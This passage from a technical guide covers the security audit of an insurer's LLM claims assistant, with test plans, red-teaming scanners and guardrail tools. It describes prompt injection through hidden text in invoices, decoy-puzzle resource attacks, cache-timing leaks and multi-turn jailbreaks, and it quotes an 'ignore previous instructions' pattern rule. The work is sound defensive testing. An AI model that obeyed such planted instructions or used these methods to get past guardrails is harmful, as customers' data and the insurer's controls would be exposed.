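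The Council also wants companies to define a system's purpose, permissions and data access before they choose the system, and to test its safeguards before extensive functional testing. This order makes sense, though many projects would find it inconvenient, because removing one of an assistant's tools after weeks of functional testing means repeating much of that work.

For agents that can read unencrypted cardholder data, the Council recommends explicit human approval of any action involving that data. In other cases, it accepts monitoring without approval of each action, provided the company has defined which actions the agent may take, when to shut it down and how to reverse its changes. These conditions are easy to turn into audit checks. For example, an auditor can ask who is able to shut the assistant down overnight and watch that person do it.

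Banks in the United States face firmer expectations. The national bank regulator has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, with sections on testing, documentation and outside suppliers (OCC, 2026). A bank that ignored the framework could expect critical questions at its next examination.

### What the frameworks miss when the model is rented

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations against six security goals for rented models. The goals are to protect the model and its instructions, protect users' data, keep the model's behaviour within its rules, provide and bill for the model as agreed with the customer, keep the service available at a bounded cost, and make outputs traceable.

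Their mapping shows what a plan built on a single framework would miss. OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS both cover the first three goals, along with availability and cost. NIST's generative AI profile covers data privacy and information security but does not list resource abuse as a risk. None of the frameworks requires that customers be able to verify how many tokens they paid for. This matters most with reasoning models, because customers also pay for the hidden intermediate text these models produce before answering, which often has more than ten times as many tokens as the answer. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and for the Cloud Security Alliance they cover its threat taxonomy and red-teaming guide, so they don't apply to its Controls Matrix.

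By contrast, OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse, but none of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues coded addresses it. One attack they describe, OverThink, plants decoy puzzles in text that a reasoning model retrieves. The model works through the puzzles but still gives the same answer, so checking the answers would not reveal the attack. On one set of questions, the model took up to 46 times as long. If an ordinary email costs the insurer 2 pence in model fees and fees rose in proportion to the time taken, a thousand doctored emails would cost up to £920 instead of £20.

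The insurer can still limit tokens per request or spending per day. Such limits are routine engineering that few people would write a paper about, so they would rarely appear in the team's collection of research papers. The team also warns that its counts for neglected topics are lower bounds. But the insurer can't cite published tests of these limits from this collection, so it should run its own, for example by sending emails full of puzzles and checking that the client stops at the cap.

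Customers can deploy only 20 of the review's 50 defences without the model provider's help, which affects how the plan assigns work. The insurer can't install the other 30 itself, but the auditor can ask the provider about them or look for a clause in the contract.

### Step one: data flows and trust boundaries

The auditor first diagrams where text enters the claims assistant, where it goes and what actions it can trigger. An invoice, for instance, passes from the mailbox through text-extraction software into the context window and on to the model, whose output may call the message tool. The diagram should also show where the assistant saves text to its memory or to claim records, because that text will return to the assistant later. It is safer to base the diagram on the running system's settings and logs than on the design documents, which describe the intended system.

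Next come the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parties who have no reason to trust each other. Zhou and colleagues identify five in a rented-model service, and the insurer can do something different about each:

| Boundary | Example for the insurer | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Between outside callers and the service | A customer sends thousands of requests | Test the limits |
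| Between customers of the same provider | Another company's requests share the same hardware | Ask the provider |
| Inside the context window | The system prompt sits beside an invoice | Test, and look for rules in the client |
| Between the insurer and the provider | The provider handles medical reports | Read the contract and compare answers over time |
| Between the provider and its suppliers | Someone tampered with the training data | Ask the provider |

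The second boundary is easy to forget. Providers save work by caching, which means storing the processed form of a prompt for reuse. A request that matches a stored prompt comes back faster, so an attacker who measures the delay can test guesses about what somebody else sent. A 2024 audit that Zhou and colleagues cite detected caching at 8 of 17 commercial providers, and 7 of those 8 shared the cache between users. The insurer can ask its provider whether it separates customers' caches, and keep the written answer as evidence.

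### Step two: risks and checkable controls

After finishing the drawing, the auditor goes through the catalogues and keeps each risk that has a path from text someone else can write to something the insurer wants to protect. Accidental leaks need a separate pass because they have no attacker to trace. The auditor should write down a reason for each risk left out. For example, "We do not train models" is a good reason to skip tests of training data, and if the insurer starts training one, the next auditor will know which line to revisit.

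Each remaining risk needs a control that specifies a component and a checkable result, such as "The lookup tool returns only claims that belong to the customer whom the client has identified." A single counterexample shows that the application fails this control. "The assistant shall protect customer data appropriately" is useless as a control because two honest auditors could disagree about whether the assistant complies.

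According to Constantin, OWASP's Steve Wilson recommends four controls that fit this form: read-only tools where possible, requests that carry only the user's own permissions, a checkpoint between the model and whatever acts on its output, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for a security company. The first three controls use ordinary code, which helps an audit because it behaves the same way each time.

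Each control should also have a stated scope. Zhou and colleagues argue that anyone making an assurance claim must specify which layers it covers and which boundaries it assumes, since a guarantee about one component may fail when that component is combined with others. For example, the statement about the lookup tool does not cover memory.

### Step three: evidence and pass thresholds

The auditor decides what will count as evidence before collecting any. Otherwise the insurer will supply whatever it has. A written policy shows what managers intended. Settings exported from the live system show what was switched on that day, and logs show what happened to real messages. Only an attack test shows what happens when somebody tries to bypass the control.

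The pass threshold depends on what enforces the control. If a rule in the client restricts where messages can go, the threshold is zero failures, and a single stray message means that the code has a fault. If the control relies on a model or a filter recognising an attack, failures occur by chance and the number of attempts matters. Suppose a filter stops all *n* attacks in a test. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

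(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 attacks, *p* is about 4.9%, and for 300 it is about 1%. So a filter that blocks all 60 test attacks could still be letting through about one in twenty. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and similar to the test attacks, but real attackers may use different ones.

A threshold for harmless traffic belongs beside each of these. An assistant that refused every email would pass any injection test.

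### The insurer's plan

Here is one row for each of the three main threats. A full plan would have more, including one for the spending cap. The tests run on a copy of the live system with invented customers.

| Threat | Catalogue entry | Control | Evidence | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | OWASP 1, prompt injection | The client sends messages about a claim only to the claimant's address on file | Live client settings; log of blocked messages | Send 300 emails and invoices with hidden orders to forward a file elsewhere | No message goes to another address; the model attempts one in under 5% of cases |
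| Information leakage | OWASP 2, sensitive information disclosure | The lookup tool returns only the identified customer's claims | Database permissions; log of lookups | Create 100 pairs of customers with the same surname; each asks about "my claim" and then about the other's | Nothing from another customer's file enters the context window |
| Poisoning | OWASP 5 and 9, poisoning and vector weaknesses | A policy wording enters the document store only after a second employee compares it with the signed original | Approval records; list of accounts that can write to the store | Upload 20 false wordings from a broker's account, then ask about each | The assistant retrieves none; every document in the live store has an approval |

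The first row has two thresholds because it measures two defences. The client's rule must never fail. The model's rate of attempts shows how often that rule is needed, so a jump from 2% to 30% after a model update would be worth investigating even if no message got out. The second row checks the context window as well as the reply, because a wrong medical report in the context may not appear in the reply being tested but could appear in a later one.

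For the first two rows, the auditor can adapt the OWASP testing guide's entries on direct injection, indirect injection and sensitive data leaks. For the third, the AI Exchange's heading "augmentation data manipulation" describes the false wording more exactly than "poisoning" does.

### Passing on paper and failing in use

An auditor who relies only on paperwork when following this plan can miss a poisoning risk. For the poisoning row, the insurer hands over its upload procedure and a register of 412 documents, each approved by a second employee. But the live store contains 431 documents. The other 19 came from an overnight job that copies email attachments into the store, which a developer added for convenience and which was missing from the diagram. Anyone who can email the insurer can therefore poison its policy wordings. The threshold in the table exposes the problem because the auditor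 has to start from the store and look for each document's approval. Checking the register for missing signatures would find nothing.

Live tests can mislead too. In the leakage row, the testers create 200 new customers, and the lookup tool never confuses them. But the assistant also stores notes from real customers' earlier conversations, and in this example it searches those notes by surname. A returning customer asks about a claim and receives a summary of someone else's injuries, which came from the notes and never passed through the lookup tool. The control on the lookup tool worked, but the testers missed this leak because their new customers had no notes to mix up. They should have given each invented customer a few old conversations first.

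The application can fail the manipulation row months after correctly passing it. Suppose the insurer adds a tool that lets customers change their address by writing to the assistant. A hidden instruction in an invoice can now make the assistant replace the claimant's address with the fraudster's and then send the file. The control allows the message because it goes to the address on record, so the log of blocked messages stays empty.

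The PCI Council advises companies to keep monitoring and revalidating AI systems throughout deployment, which is the right response to this kind of change. NIST (2026) also argues for continuous monitoring and updating, based on a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. The insurer can apply this advice by listing the events that reopen the plan, with any new tool at the top. Adding the address tool would have prompted the auditor to return to the diagram, where a new arrow runs from the assistant to the field that the control relies on. The client could then require the customer to confirm any change from the old address before it takes effect.

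## Testing the application with automated scanners and human testers

The insurer's test plan calls for 300 emails and invoices with hidden instructions. Scanners can automate most of the work of writing them, sending them and checking which ones succeeded, but people still have to set up the scanners, check their results and look for attacks that the scanners' makers didn't anticipate.

### How a scanner works

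garak, a free scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, works in a typical way. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, a page of its manual, a scan goes through these steps:

1. A probe supplies prompts that target one weakness, such as a tendency to disclose the system prompt.
2. An optional component rewrites the prompts, for example by translating or paraphrasing them.
3. A connector, which garak calls a "generator", sends each prompt to the application and collects the reply.
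4. A detector checks the reply for one kind of failure.
5. An evaluator turns the detector's verdicts into passes and fails, which go into a report.

For the claims assistant, a probe might send 40 requests for the hidden system prompt. The detector could compare each reply with the real prompt and record a failure if it found a long matching passage. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a single reply is weak evidence. By default, garak collects five replies per prompt, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

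Scanners can label their results with catalogue entries, but the labels may be out of date. *How to red team LLM applications*, the guide to another scanner, Promptfoo, numbers excessive agency LLM08. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list gives it that number, so an auditor who copied the label into a report would point readers to the wrong entry.

### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

garak comes with more than 190 ready-made probes, which makes it convenient for a broad first scan. In the paper that introduced it, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe it as a tool for discovering weaknesses and argue that treating its results as a benchmark would be pointless, because each run can use different settings and a failure that matters in one product may not matter in another. garak's reports now also grade each result against other recently tested systems. The insurer should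 give that grade little weight, since an above-average score could still include a leaked medical report.

PyRIT is Microsoft's Python toolkit for building attacks. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that the company's AI red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations. A tester can use it to send an attack by email or add one to a web page, which makes it useful for testing an application that reads invoices from strangers.

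promptfoo generates tests for a particular application from a description that the tester writes. Its plugins produce harmful requests, and its strategies determine how to deliver them. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* gives the number of plugins as 157.

| | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything from a bare model to a full application, through web interfaces or Python code | Local and hosted models, plus delivery by email or web page | More than 30 types, including web interfaces, browsers and custom code |
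| Multi-turn attacks | Some probes, with five attack rounds by default in one of them | Several published methods, in which one model attacks another | Five strategies |
| Scoring | Word searches, trained classifiers and, in some probes, a judging model | Rules, classifiers or a judging model; yes/no, scales or categories | Mainly a judging model, GPT-5 by default |
| Ownership and upkeep | NVIDIA; version 0.18.0 in December 2026; open source | Microsoft; open source, with outside contributors as of 2024 | OpenAI since 2026; still open source |

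A multi-turn attack spreads a forbidden request over several messages, usually starting with something harmless. According to Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, when the application refuses, the attacking software goes back to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different approach. promptfoo resends the whole conversation with every message by default, so the tester must change this setting if the claims assistant keeps its own history. The assistant also asks customers for a policy number before it helps them. promptfoo can answer such questions, but this feature is off by default. Without it, many attacks could stall at the first question, and the scan would then look clean because those attacks never got started.

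promptfoo's ownership changed recently. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company and would keep developing the open-source project. Promptfoo now states on its project page that it is part of OpenAI. A company that sells models therefore owns a tool that customers use to compare models, and the default judge is one of its own. Anyone can still inspect the code, and testers can choose a different judge, which would be sensible if the insurer were comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's. NVIDIA and Microsoft also sell AI products, so switching scanners would not remove the conflict of interest.

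### Testing the whole application in a safe copy

Connecting a scanner directly to the rented model is easiest, but this leaves out the insurer's document store, tools, memory and guardrails. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that garak tests how easily someone can elicit certain behaviour from a model and doesn't address wider system problems such as insufficient access controls. Newer versions of garak include a probe module for agents, but the tester still has to connect the scanner to the application.

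Connecting the scanner to the chat window is better but still leaves gaps. The attack in the insurer's plan arrives by email and tries to make the assistant send a message to the wrong address. When promptfoo tests a web interface, it takes the application's output from the interface's response. The assistant could reply politely in the chat while its message tool sent a medical file elsewhere, and a judge that read only the reply would pass it. To catch this, the tester has to compare the scanner's results with the log of tool calls and the contents of a test mailbox.

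Testers need several accounts to check access rights. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* lists plugins that check whether someone can trick an agent into opening records or using functions beyond their permissions. For the claims assistant, the tester could log in as one invented customer and try to obtain another's claim.

The insurer plans to run its tests on a copy of the live system, because an attack that worked on the live claims assistant could send a real customer's file to a stranger or save false instructions in the assistant's memory. Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak can affect production systems, so testers should use it only with proper authorisation. In the copy, the message tool should deliver only to test mailboxes, and the tools should have their own passwords and a spending limit. In other respects, the copy should match the live system as closely as possible,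 including the model version, the filters and any overnight jobs that add documents.

The tester should also restore the copy's memory and document store after each attack, because text left over from one attack could cause the next to succeed or fail. Attacks that work through memory are an exception, since they need at least two conversations with no reset between them.

Testing with invented customers, as the plan requires, also matters because the scanner may send data off the user's machine. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* says the tool can generate attacks and grade replies locally or remotely, depending on the configuration. With remote grading, the company receives the application's replies. Promptfoo's project page, however, says that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine.

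### What human testers find

Scanners now do much of the repetitive work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a shift from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation. Running many tests helps because AI models are unpredictable, and a team needs many attempts to estimate how often something fails.

Human testers are better than scanners at finding failures that depend on how the business works. A tester who understands insurance might ask the assistant to change a claimant's address, then request the file a day later. Each request would look routine on its own. Another tester might notice that an otherwise correct answer mentions a different customer's injury, which a detector that checks only for hidden instructions would miss. Testers can also talk to claims handlers and discover that they approve payments based on the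 assistant's summary without opening the invoice.

Human testers also used to have an advantage in attacks that unfold over a conversation. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* introduced GOAT, a method for automating these multi-turn attacks. The paper criticises most earlier automated methods for not reflecting how ordinary users exploit a conversation, and manual testing for being slow and often expensive. Both garak and promptfoo now include GOAT, which has narrowed the gap between automated and human testing.

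Automated attacks can still depend on human ideas. Lopez Munoz and colleagues had PyRIT attack Gandalf, a ten-level game in which players try to get passwords out of a chatbot. PyRIT used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the messages and extracted the passwords for the first four levels. But the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o already suggested particular tricks, so the result doesn't show that the software could have found them by itself, though newer models may need less help.

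The insurer could have people explore the copy for a few days and then turn each problem they find into an automated test. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the guide to another open-source toolkit, recommends keeping successful attacks as a set to rerun. The insurer could then check for the same problems after every model update.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test sends a fixed list of prompts, while an adaptive test changes its attacks based on how the application responds. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes the tool's adaptive mode, which checks each reply for a vulnerability and, if it finds none, uses the earlier attempts to write a follow-up attack. It continues until an attack works or it reaches a set limit.

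Static tests are good for comparisons. If 6 of 300 emails succeed in November and 40 of the same emails succeed after a model update, something has probably got worse. The result doesn't show how the assistant would fare against a fraudster who reads its refusals and rewrites the invoice. Fixed lists also become less useful over time, because published prompts can end up in models' training data. Derczynski and colleagues point out that scores can then keep rising while the list becomes less representative of real attacks.

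Adaptive tests are better evidence about a determined attacker. One confirmed success proves that there is a way in. If no attack succeeds, the insurer can claim only that this attacking software didn't find one in this many attempts. The number of attempts matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports that several defences survived 250 attacks without breaking completely but failed in longer runs.

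Multi-turn and static tests count successful attacks differently. Two of promptfoo's multi-turn strategies stop by default after the first success, so a "20% success rate" could mean that the attack eventually succeeded in one conversation in five. In a static test, it would usually mean that one message in five succeeded. The audit report should state whether the rate counts conversations or messages.

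### What a clean result proves

The formula from the test plan, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, also gives a 95% upper bound *p* on the attack success rate after *n* independent attempts have all failed. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves a simple rule:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 300 attempts, the rule gives the same 1% as before. This sounds reassuring until one considers an attacker who keeps trying. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

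1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So even after 300 attempts without a failure, someone who sent 100 emails could still have a better than even chance of getting the assistant to give way. To bring the upper bound on that chance down to 5%, the insurer would need about 5,800 attempts without a failure. At 2 pence per email in model fees, these would cost only about £116, but it is harder to come up with 5,800 attempts that are really independent.

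Attack prompts tend to be related. The insurer's 300 emails might contain ten basic ideas, each in 30 wordings. If all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has produced only ten independent results, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. Real prompts usually fall between this case and full independence, so the auditor should report the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of messages. Repeated replies to the same prompt raise the same problem. At garak's default setting, 300 replies come from only 60 prompts.

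The 63% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every prompt works one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred works every time. In the first case, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding. In the second, an attacker who picks a prompt at random and keeps resending it has only a 1% chance, while one who tries all 100 prompts is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from refusals may also exceed 63%, because their attempts improve over time.

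garak has a measure that helps to tell these cases apart. According to garak's *Reporting*, hit@*k* estimates how often at least one of *k* replies to the same prompt is a successful attack. Suppose a scan sends five prompts and collects five replies to each. If every prompt succeeds once, the overall success rate is 20% but hit@5 is 100%. If one prompt succeeds all five times and the others never do, the overall rate is again 20%, and so is hit@5. The first application has five weaknesses that an attacker can exploit by retrying. The second has one that works at once, and a specific fix might remove it.

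garak also calculates a 95% confidence interval when it has at least 30 results. It uses the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws random samples from the results to see how much the success rate varies. A basic bootstrap is no help after a clean scan, because every sample drawn from 300 failed attacks also contains only failed attacks. The 3 ÷ *n* rule is the better choice there.

### When the automatic judge is wrong

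All these calculations depend on the scanner recognising successful attacks. garak's simplest detectors search for particular words, so they miss harmful replies that use different ones. A judging model handles varied wording better but may lack information about what the application should do. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* names vague descriptions of the application as the main cause of false alarms. If the description omits that customers may see their own claim records, the judge could mark a correct answer as a data leak. It could also miss a real leak if the description doesn't specify whose records the customer may see.

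Even a fairly accurate judge can inflate the measured success rate when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks on the claims assistant really succeed, and the judge catches 80% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failed attacks. It reports 65 successes, of which 16 are real and 49 are false. The measured success rate is then 6.5% instead of 2%, and about three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes.

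The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include replies that the judge passed, since reading only the flagged ones would never reveal a missed attack. Here, people could read all 65 flagged replies and a random 200 of the other 935. They would find the 16 real successes among the flagged replies. If they found no successful attacks in the sample of 200, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would put the upper bound on missed attacks at 1.5% of the 935, or about 14. The insurer could then report between 16 and about 30 successes instead of 65.

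It helps if two people label some of the same replies. If they often disagree, the definition of success is probably too vague for the judging model to apply consistently. The auditor can then clarify the definition and give the judge examples, which Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* recommends. The page also explains how to correct individual verdicts by hand. An audit file should keep the original verdicts alongside the corrections so others can check the changes.

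garak's developers test some of its detectors on labelled replies and publish two measures, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. Some of the labels come from language models, and some detectors have no scores at all. In any case, precision depends on how common failures are, so a published figure may not hold for the claims assistant.

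The best way to reduce errors by a judging model is to use checks that don't need one. If the tester gives an invented customer a unique policy number, ordinary code can search for that number in replies to other customers. The mail log likewise shows whether a file went to the wrong address. A judging model is more useful for questions such as whether the assistant promised a payout, since a promise can be worded in many ways.

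### A published test based on the OWASP list

*Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tests ten of Meta's Llama models on 100 attack prompts that the researchers wrote, ten for each risk on the 2025 OWASP list. Five are general-purpose models, and the other five are versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers asked each model whether each prompt was safe and counted a detection if its short answer contained the word "unsafe".

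| Model | Type | Prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | Safety classifier | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | General | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 54% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Safety classifier | 33% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B-INT8 | Compressed safety classifier | 28% |
| Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision | Safety classifier for text and images | 28% |
| Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B | Older safety classifier | 7% |
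| Meta-Llama-3-8B | General | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0% |

Shahin and Alsmadi's test design can't support their conclusion that small, specialised models often do better at security than large general ones. All 100 prompts were attacks, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. Llama-3.2-1B may have recognised 73 attacks, or it may just write "unsafe" often. The two models that scored zero may have failed to answer in the expected form, since neither was trained to follow instructions.

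The evidence on individual risks is weaker still. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected all ten prompt injections and none of the ten attempts to obtain a system prompt. The researchers describe it as highly resilient to prompt injection and almost entirely vulnerable to system prompt leakage, but ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The researchers also didn't attack a system prompt. The model failed to label ten requests as unsafe, which doesn't show whether it would have obeyed them.

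A model can't assess some of the risks by reading a prompt. For example, whether the insurer's document search returns another client's files depends on the search's permissions. The study is best read as a small comparison of possible input filters, and it doesn't report the false-positive rates a buyer would need.

The researchers published their prompts, so the insurer could turn them into a better test. It could drop the ones that don't apply to the claims assistant, rewrite the others as customer emails and invoices, and send them to the safe copy along with several hundred ordinary messages. It could then check the tool logs for attacks the assistant acted on and count how many ordinary messages its filters blocked.

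## How guardrail tools work

A scanner tests the claims assistant on one day, whereas a guardrail runs on every request. To judge a guardrail, the auditor needs to know which text it receives, how it reaches a verdict, and what the application does if the guardrail returns no verdict.

### Where a guardrail can act

NeMo Guardrails, a free library from NVIDIA, can check a request at the five points listed in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. The claims assistant could use all of them:

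| Point | What the check receives | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | What is in documents that the software fetches later |
| Retrieved text | Passages from the document store | Whether a policy wording is genuine |
| Dialogue flow | The conversation so far | Whether an attachment on the right topic contains a hidden order |
| Tool call | The function, its arguments and its result | Why the model chose this call |
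| Output | The reply, before the customer reads it | What the tools have already done |

A dialogue check sorts each message into a standard type, such as "asks about a payout", and steers the conversation along a path the developer has written. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input check can reject a message or alter it, for example by masking a bank account number before the model receives it.

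Input and output checks are the most common, but on their own those two could easily miss the hidden order in the repairer's invoice.

What counts as "user input" depends on how the developers connected the mailbox to the assistant. If the client passes each email to the model as the user's message, an input check covers it. If the assistant fetches emails with a tool, they arrive as tool results, and the input check never receives them.

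### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

Pattern rules search text for fixed formats or phrases, such as a 16-digit card number or "ignore previous instructions". They are fast and give the same answer every time, but an attacker can get past them by rewording. They can also match harmless text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for finding Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits and can disguise an instruction. As published, the rule matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which would include the word "roof". The working code may be stricter, but it makes sense to test any pattern rule on a few thousand ordinary emails before switching it on.

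Small trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. Reflex-Guard turns a prompt into an embedding **x** of 384 numbers. The simplest of its seven classifiers multiplies these by learned weights **w**, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

*z* = **w** · **x** + *b*

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The guardrail blocks the prompt if *p* is at or above a threshold, 0.25 by default. An email with *z* = −2 has a *p* of about 0.12 and would pass. Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to catch one family of attacks, which hide a request inside a harmless-looking template. At that setting, the guardrail would block the same email. Two companies running identical software can therefore have very different protection. The whole check takes 37.6 milliseconds. The tests did not cover conversations over several turns, evasion through other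 languages, or indirect injection, which is the insurer's main worry.

A general-purpose model can also act as judge. The developer describes in ordinary language what to block, and the model outputs yes or no. This needs no training data, and the instructions can draw fine distinctions, such as between an email that mentions an attack and one that contains it. But the judge reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate the judge as well. General models are also slower. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems in *BELLS-O* and found that specialised ones screened content about five times as fast.

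Personal-data detectors combine patterns for data such as card numbers with models that recognise names and addresses. They can identify an address but not whose it is, so they cannot distinguish a customer's own address, which the claims assistant has good reason to give, from someone else's. Developers choose which kinds of data to look for at each point. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* cover names, email addresses and card numbers in the input but only names and email addresses in the output, so an insurer that copied them would not catch card numbers in the assistant's replies.

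Format and code checks apply when other software will use the model's output. The validators listed on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, include one that checks whether a database command has valid syntax and another that looks for text a browser could run as a script. A syntax check doesn't replace database permissions, because a command that deletes every record can still have valid syntax.

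Rules on tool calls compare the model's request with what the application allows. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules for an assistant that reads security alerts and recommends responses. A request to stop a program failed the check because it contained the wrong kind of identifier. In a scenario about a misused account, the model never generated a request to disable the account, but generated one to block a network address instead. The address was valid and blocking was on the permitted list, so the rules gave no reason to reject the request. The rules could limit the damage from a poor choice of action, but they couldn't check whether the action suited the incident.

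### Six tools

Most products combine several of these techniques.

| Tool | Takes in | Returns | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Text at any of the five points | Allow, block or a changed text | 0.25.0, November 2026 |
| Guardrails AI | Mainly model output, as text or structured data | Pass or fail for each validator, then a chosen action | 0.11.0 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | A conversation and a list of harm categories | "Safe", or "unsafe" with the category | 4 |
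| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Prompts, an agent's reasoning, generated code | A verdict from each of its scanners | 2025 release |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | A prompt or reply, whole or token by token | Safe, controversial or unsafe | 2025 release |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | A user's prompt and documents, in separate fields | For each, whether it contains an attack | Hosted |

NeMo Guardrails is a framework that lets developers choose which checks run at each point. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, developers can set up several judging prompts, each with its own model, which run in order until one blocks the text. The version number in the table comes from pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, a page of download statistics.

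In Guardrails AI, each check is a validator, and the developer sets what happens when it fails. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists options such as asking the model to try again, correcting the text automatically, returning nothing, and raising an error that the client must handle. Another option, "noop", records the failure and lets the text through. It was the default until the company switched to raising an error because, according to its migration guide, new users were confused about whether their validators were working. An auditor who finds a validator in the code therefore also has to check what it does on failure. Only logging and raising an error work with streamed text, so chat windows that display a reply as the model writes it have fewer options.

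Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023, labels conversations by harm category, so it could allow an instruction to forward a claim file even when working as designed. LlamaFirewall covers more of the risks outside those categories. It includes a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, a prompted model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's request, and a scanner for insecure code.

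One version of Qwen3Guard reads complete texts, and another labels each token as the main model produces it, so the client can stop a reply partway through. The insurer can choose whether to block text that gets the middle label, "controversial". If the insurer doesn't choose, the developer who writes the connecting code will unintentionally make that decision.

Azure AI Content Safety runs on Microsoft's servers. Its attack detector, Prompt Shields, keeps the user's words separate from documents, which helps only if the insurer's client puts the invoice in the document field. Ahmed and colleagues put the network delay of hosted moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds and object that using them sends prompts outside the company. The insurer already sends medical details to the provider of its rented model, so a hosted guardrail would add a second recipient and a second contract to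 check.

### One claims email through the pipeline

Suppose a customer emails the insurer about a burst pipe and attaches the plumber's invoice. The invoice contains an instruction in white text for the assistant to send the claim file to an outside address. The insurer has a check at each stage.

1. The mail software extracts the text of the email and the invoice, including the white text. A pattern rule strips invisible characters and decodes any encoded passages. It finds none.
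2. A classifier scores the two texts separately. The email gets 0.01 and the invoice 0.12. Both are under the threshold of 0.25, so both pass.
3. The client retrieves the policy clause on water damage, and a check confirms that the clause comes from an approved document.
4. The model follows the white text and proposes a message to the outside address. A rule in the client compares the address with the one on file and blocks the call.
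5. The client ends the request, saves nothing to memory, and puts the email in a claims handler's queue with a note of which check blocked it.
6. The customer receives a standard acknowledgement.

Without the white text, the model would have drafted a reply, and an output check would have searched it for other people's personal data before the client sent it. Ending the request at step 5 is safer than returning an error to the model and letting it continue, because the invoice would stay in the context window and the model might try another route. The acknowledgement shouldn't mention the blocked address, since the sender could use it to improve the next attempt.

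Suppose the classifier at step 2 doesn't answer within two seconds. A guardrail fails open if the request then proceeds unchecked, and fails closed if the request stops. If it fails open, an attacker might get past the classifier by attaching a 400-page document to slow it down. If it fails closed, the same attacker can hold up other customers' claims. Failing closed is better for email, since a claim can wait an hour in a queue. In the chat window, the client could turn off the tools and answer only general questions from public policy documents until the classifier recovers.

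Errors are harder to notice than timeouts because software can record them as passes. NVIDIA's notes for version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails list several fixes for this problem. In the library's optional faster engine, a streamed reply now stops if its check hits an error, and an unreadable answer from a safety model no longer counts as a successful check. The interface for running checks on their own now reports an error instead of a pass when the requested checks can't run on the messages supplied.

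A supplier can also cause the error. Guardrails AI used to run some validators' models on its own servers, and its *Migrating to 0.11.0* gives 6 August 2026 as the servers' shutdown date. An application that still called them after that date would get an error on every request. If it failed open, it would have run without those validators since then, and customers would not have noticed.

### The cost of chained checks

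Koutidis and colleagues measured how much several checks in a row slow an application down. They placed a NeMo Guardrails proxy, a program that relays all traffic, between their security assistant and its model. An ordinary request took three consecutive calls to the same 14-billion-parameter model on one Apple computer, for the input check, the main response and the output check. The test set had 200 adversarial inputs disguised as log entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. For comparison, they also asked the model to classify each input without the proxy.

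The detection rate rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, and the false-positive rate rose from zero to 0.1%. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, but blocked inputs took only about half a second because the main model never ran.

The input check made all 189 detections. The output check slowed each ordinary request without raising the detection rate, and the experiment didn't measure how well it stops leaks, which is its main purpose. The 0.31 seconds is the time the model takes to give a very short verdict. An assistant that writes whole replies takes longer than that even without guardrails, so these checks would not make it 46 times slower.

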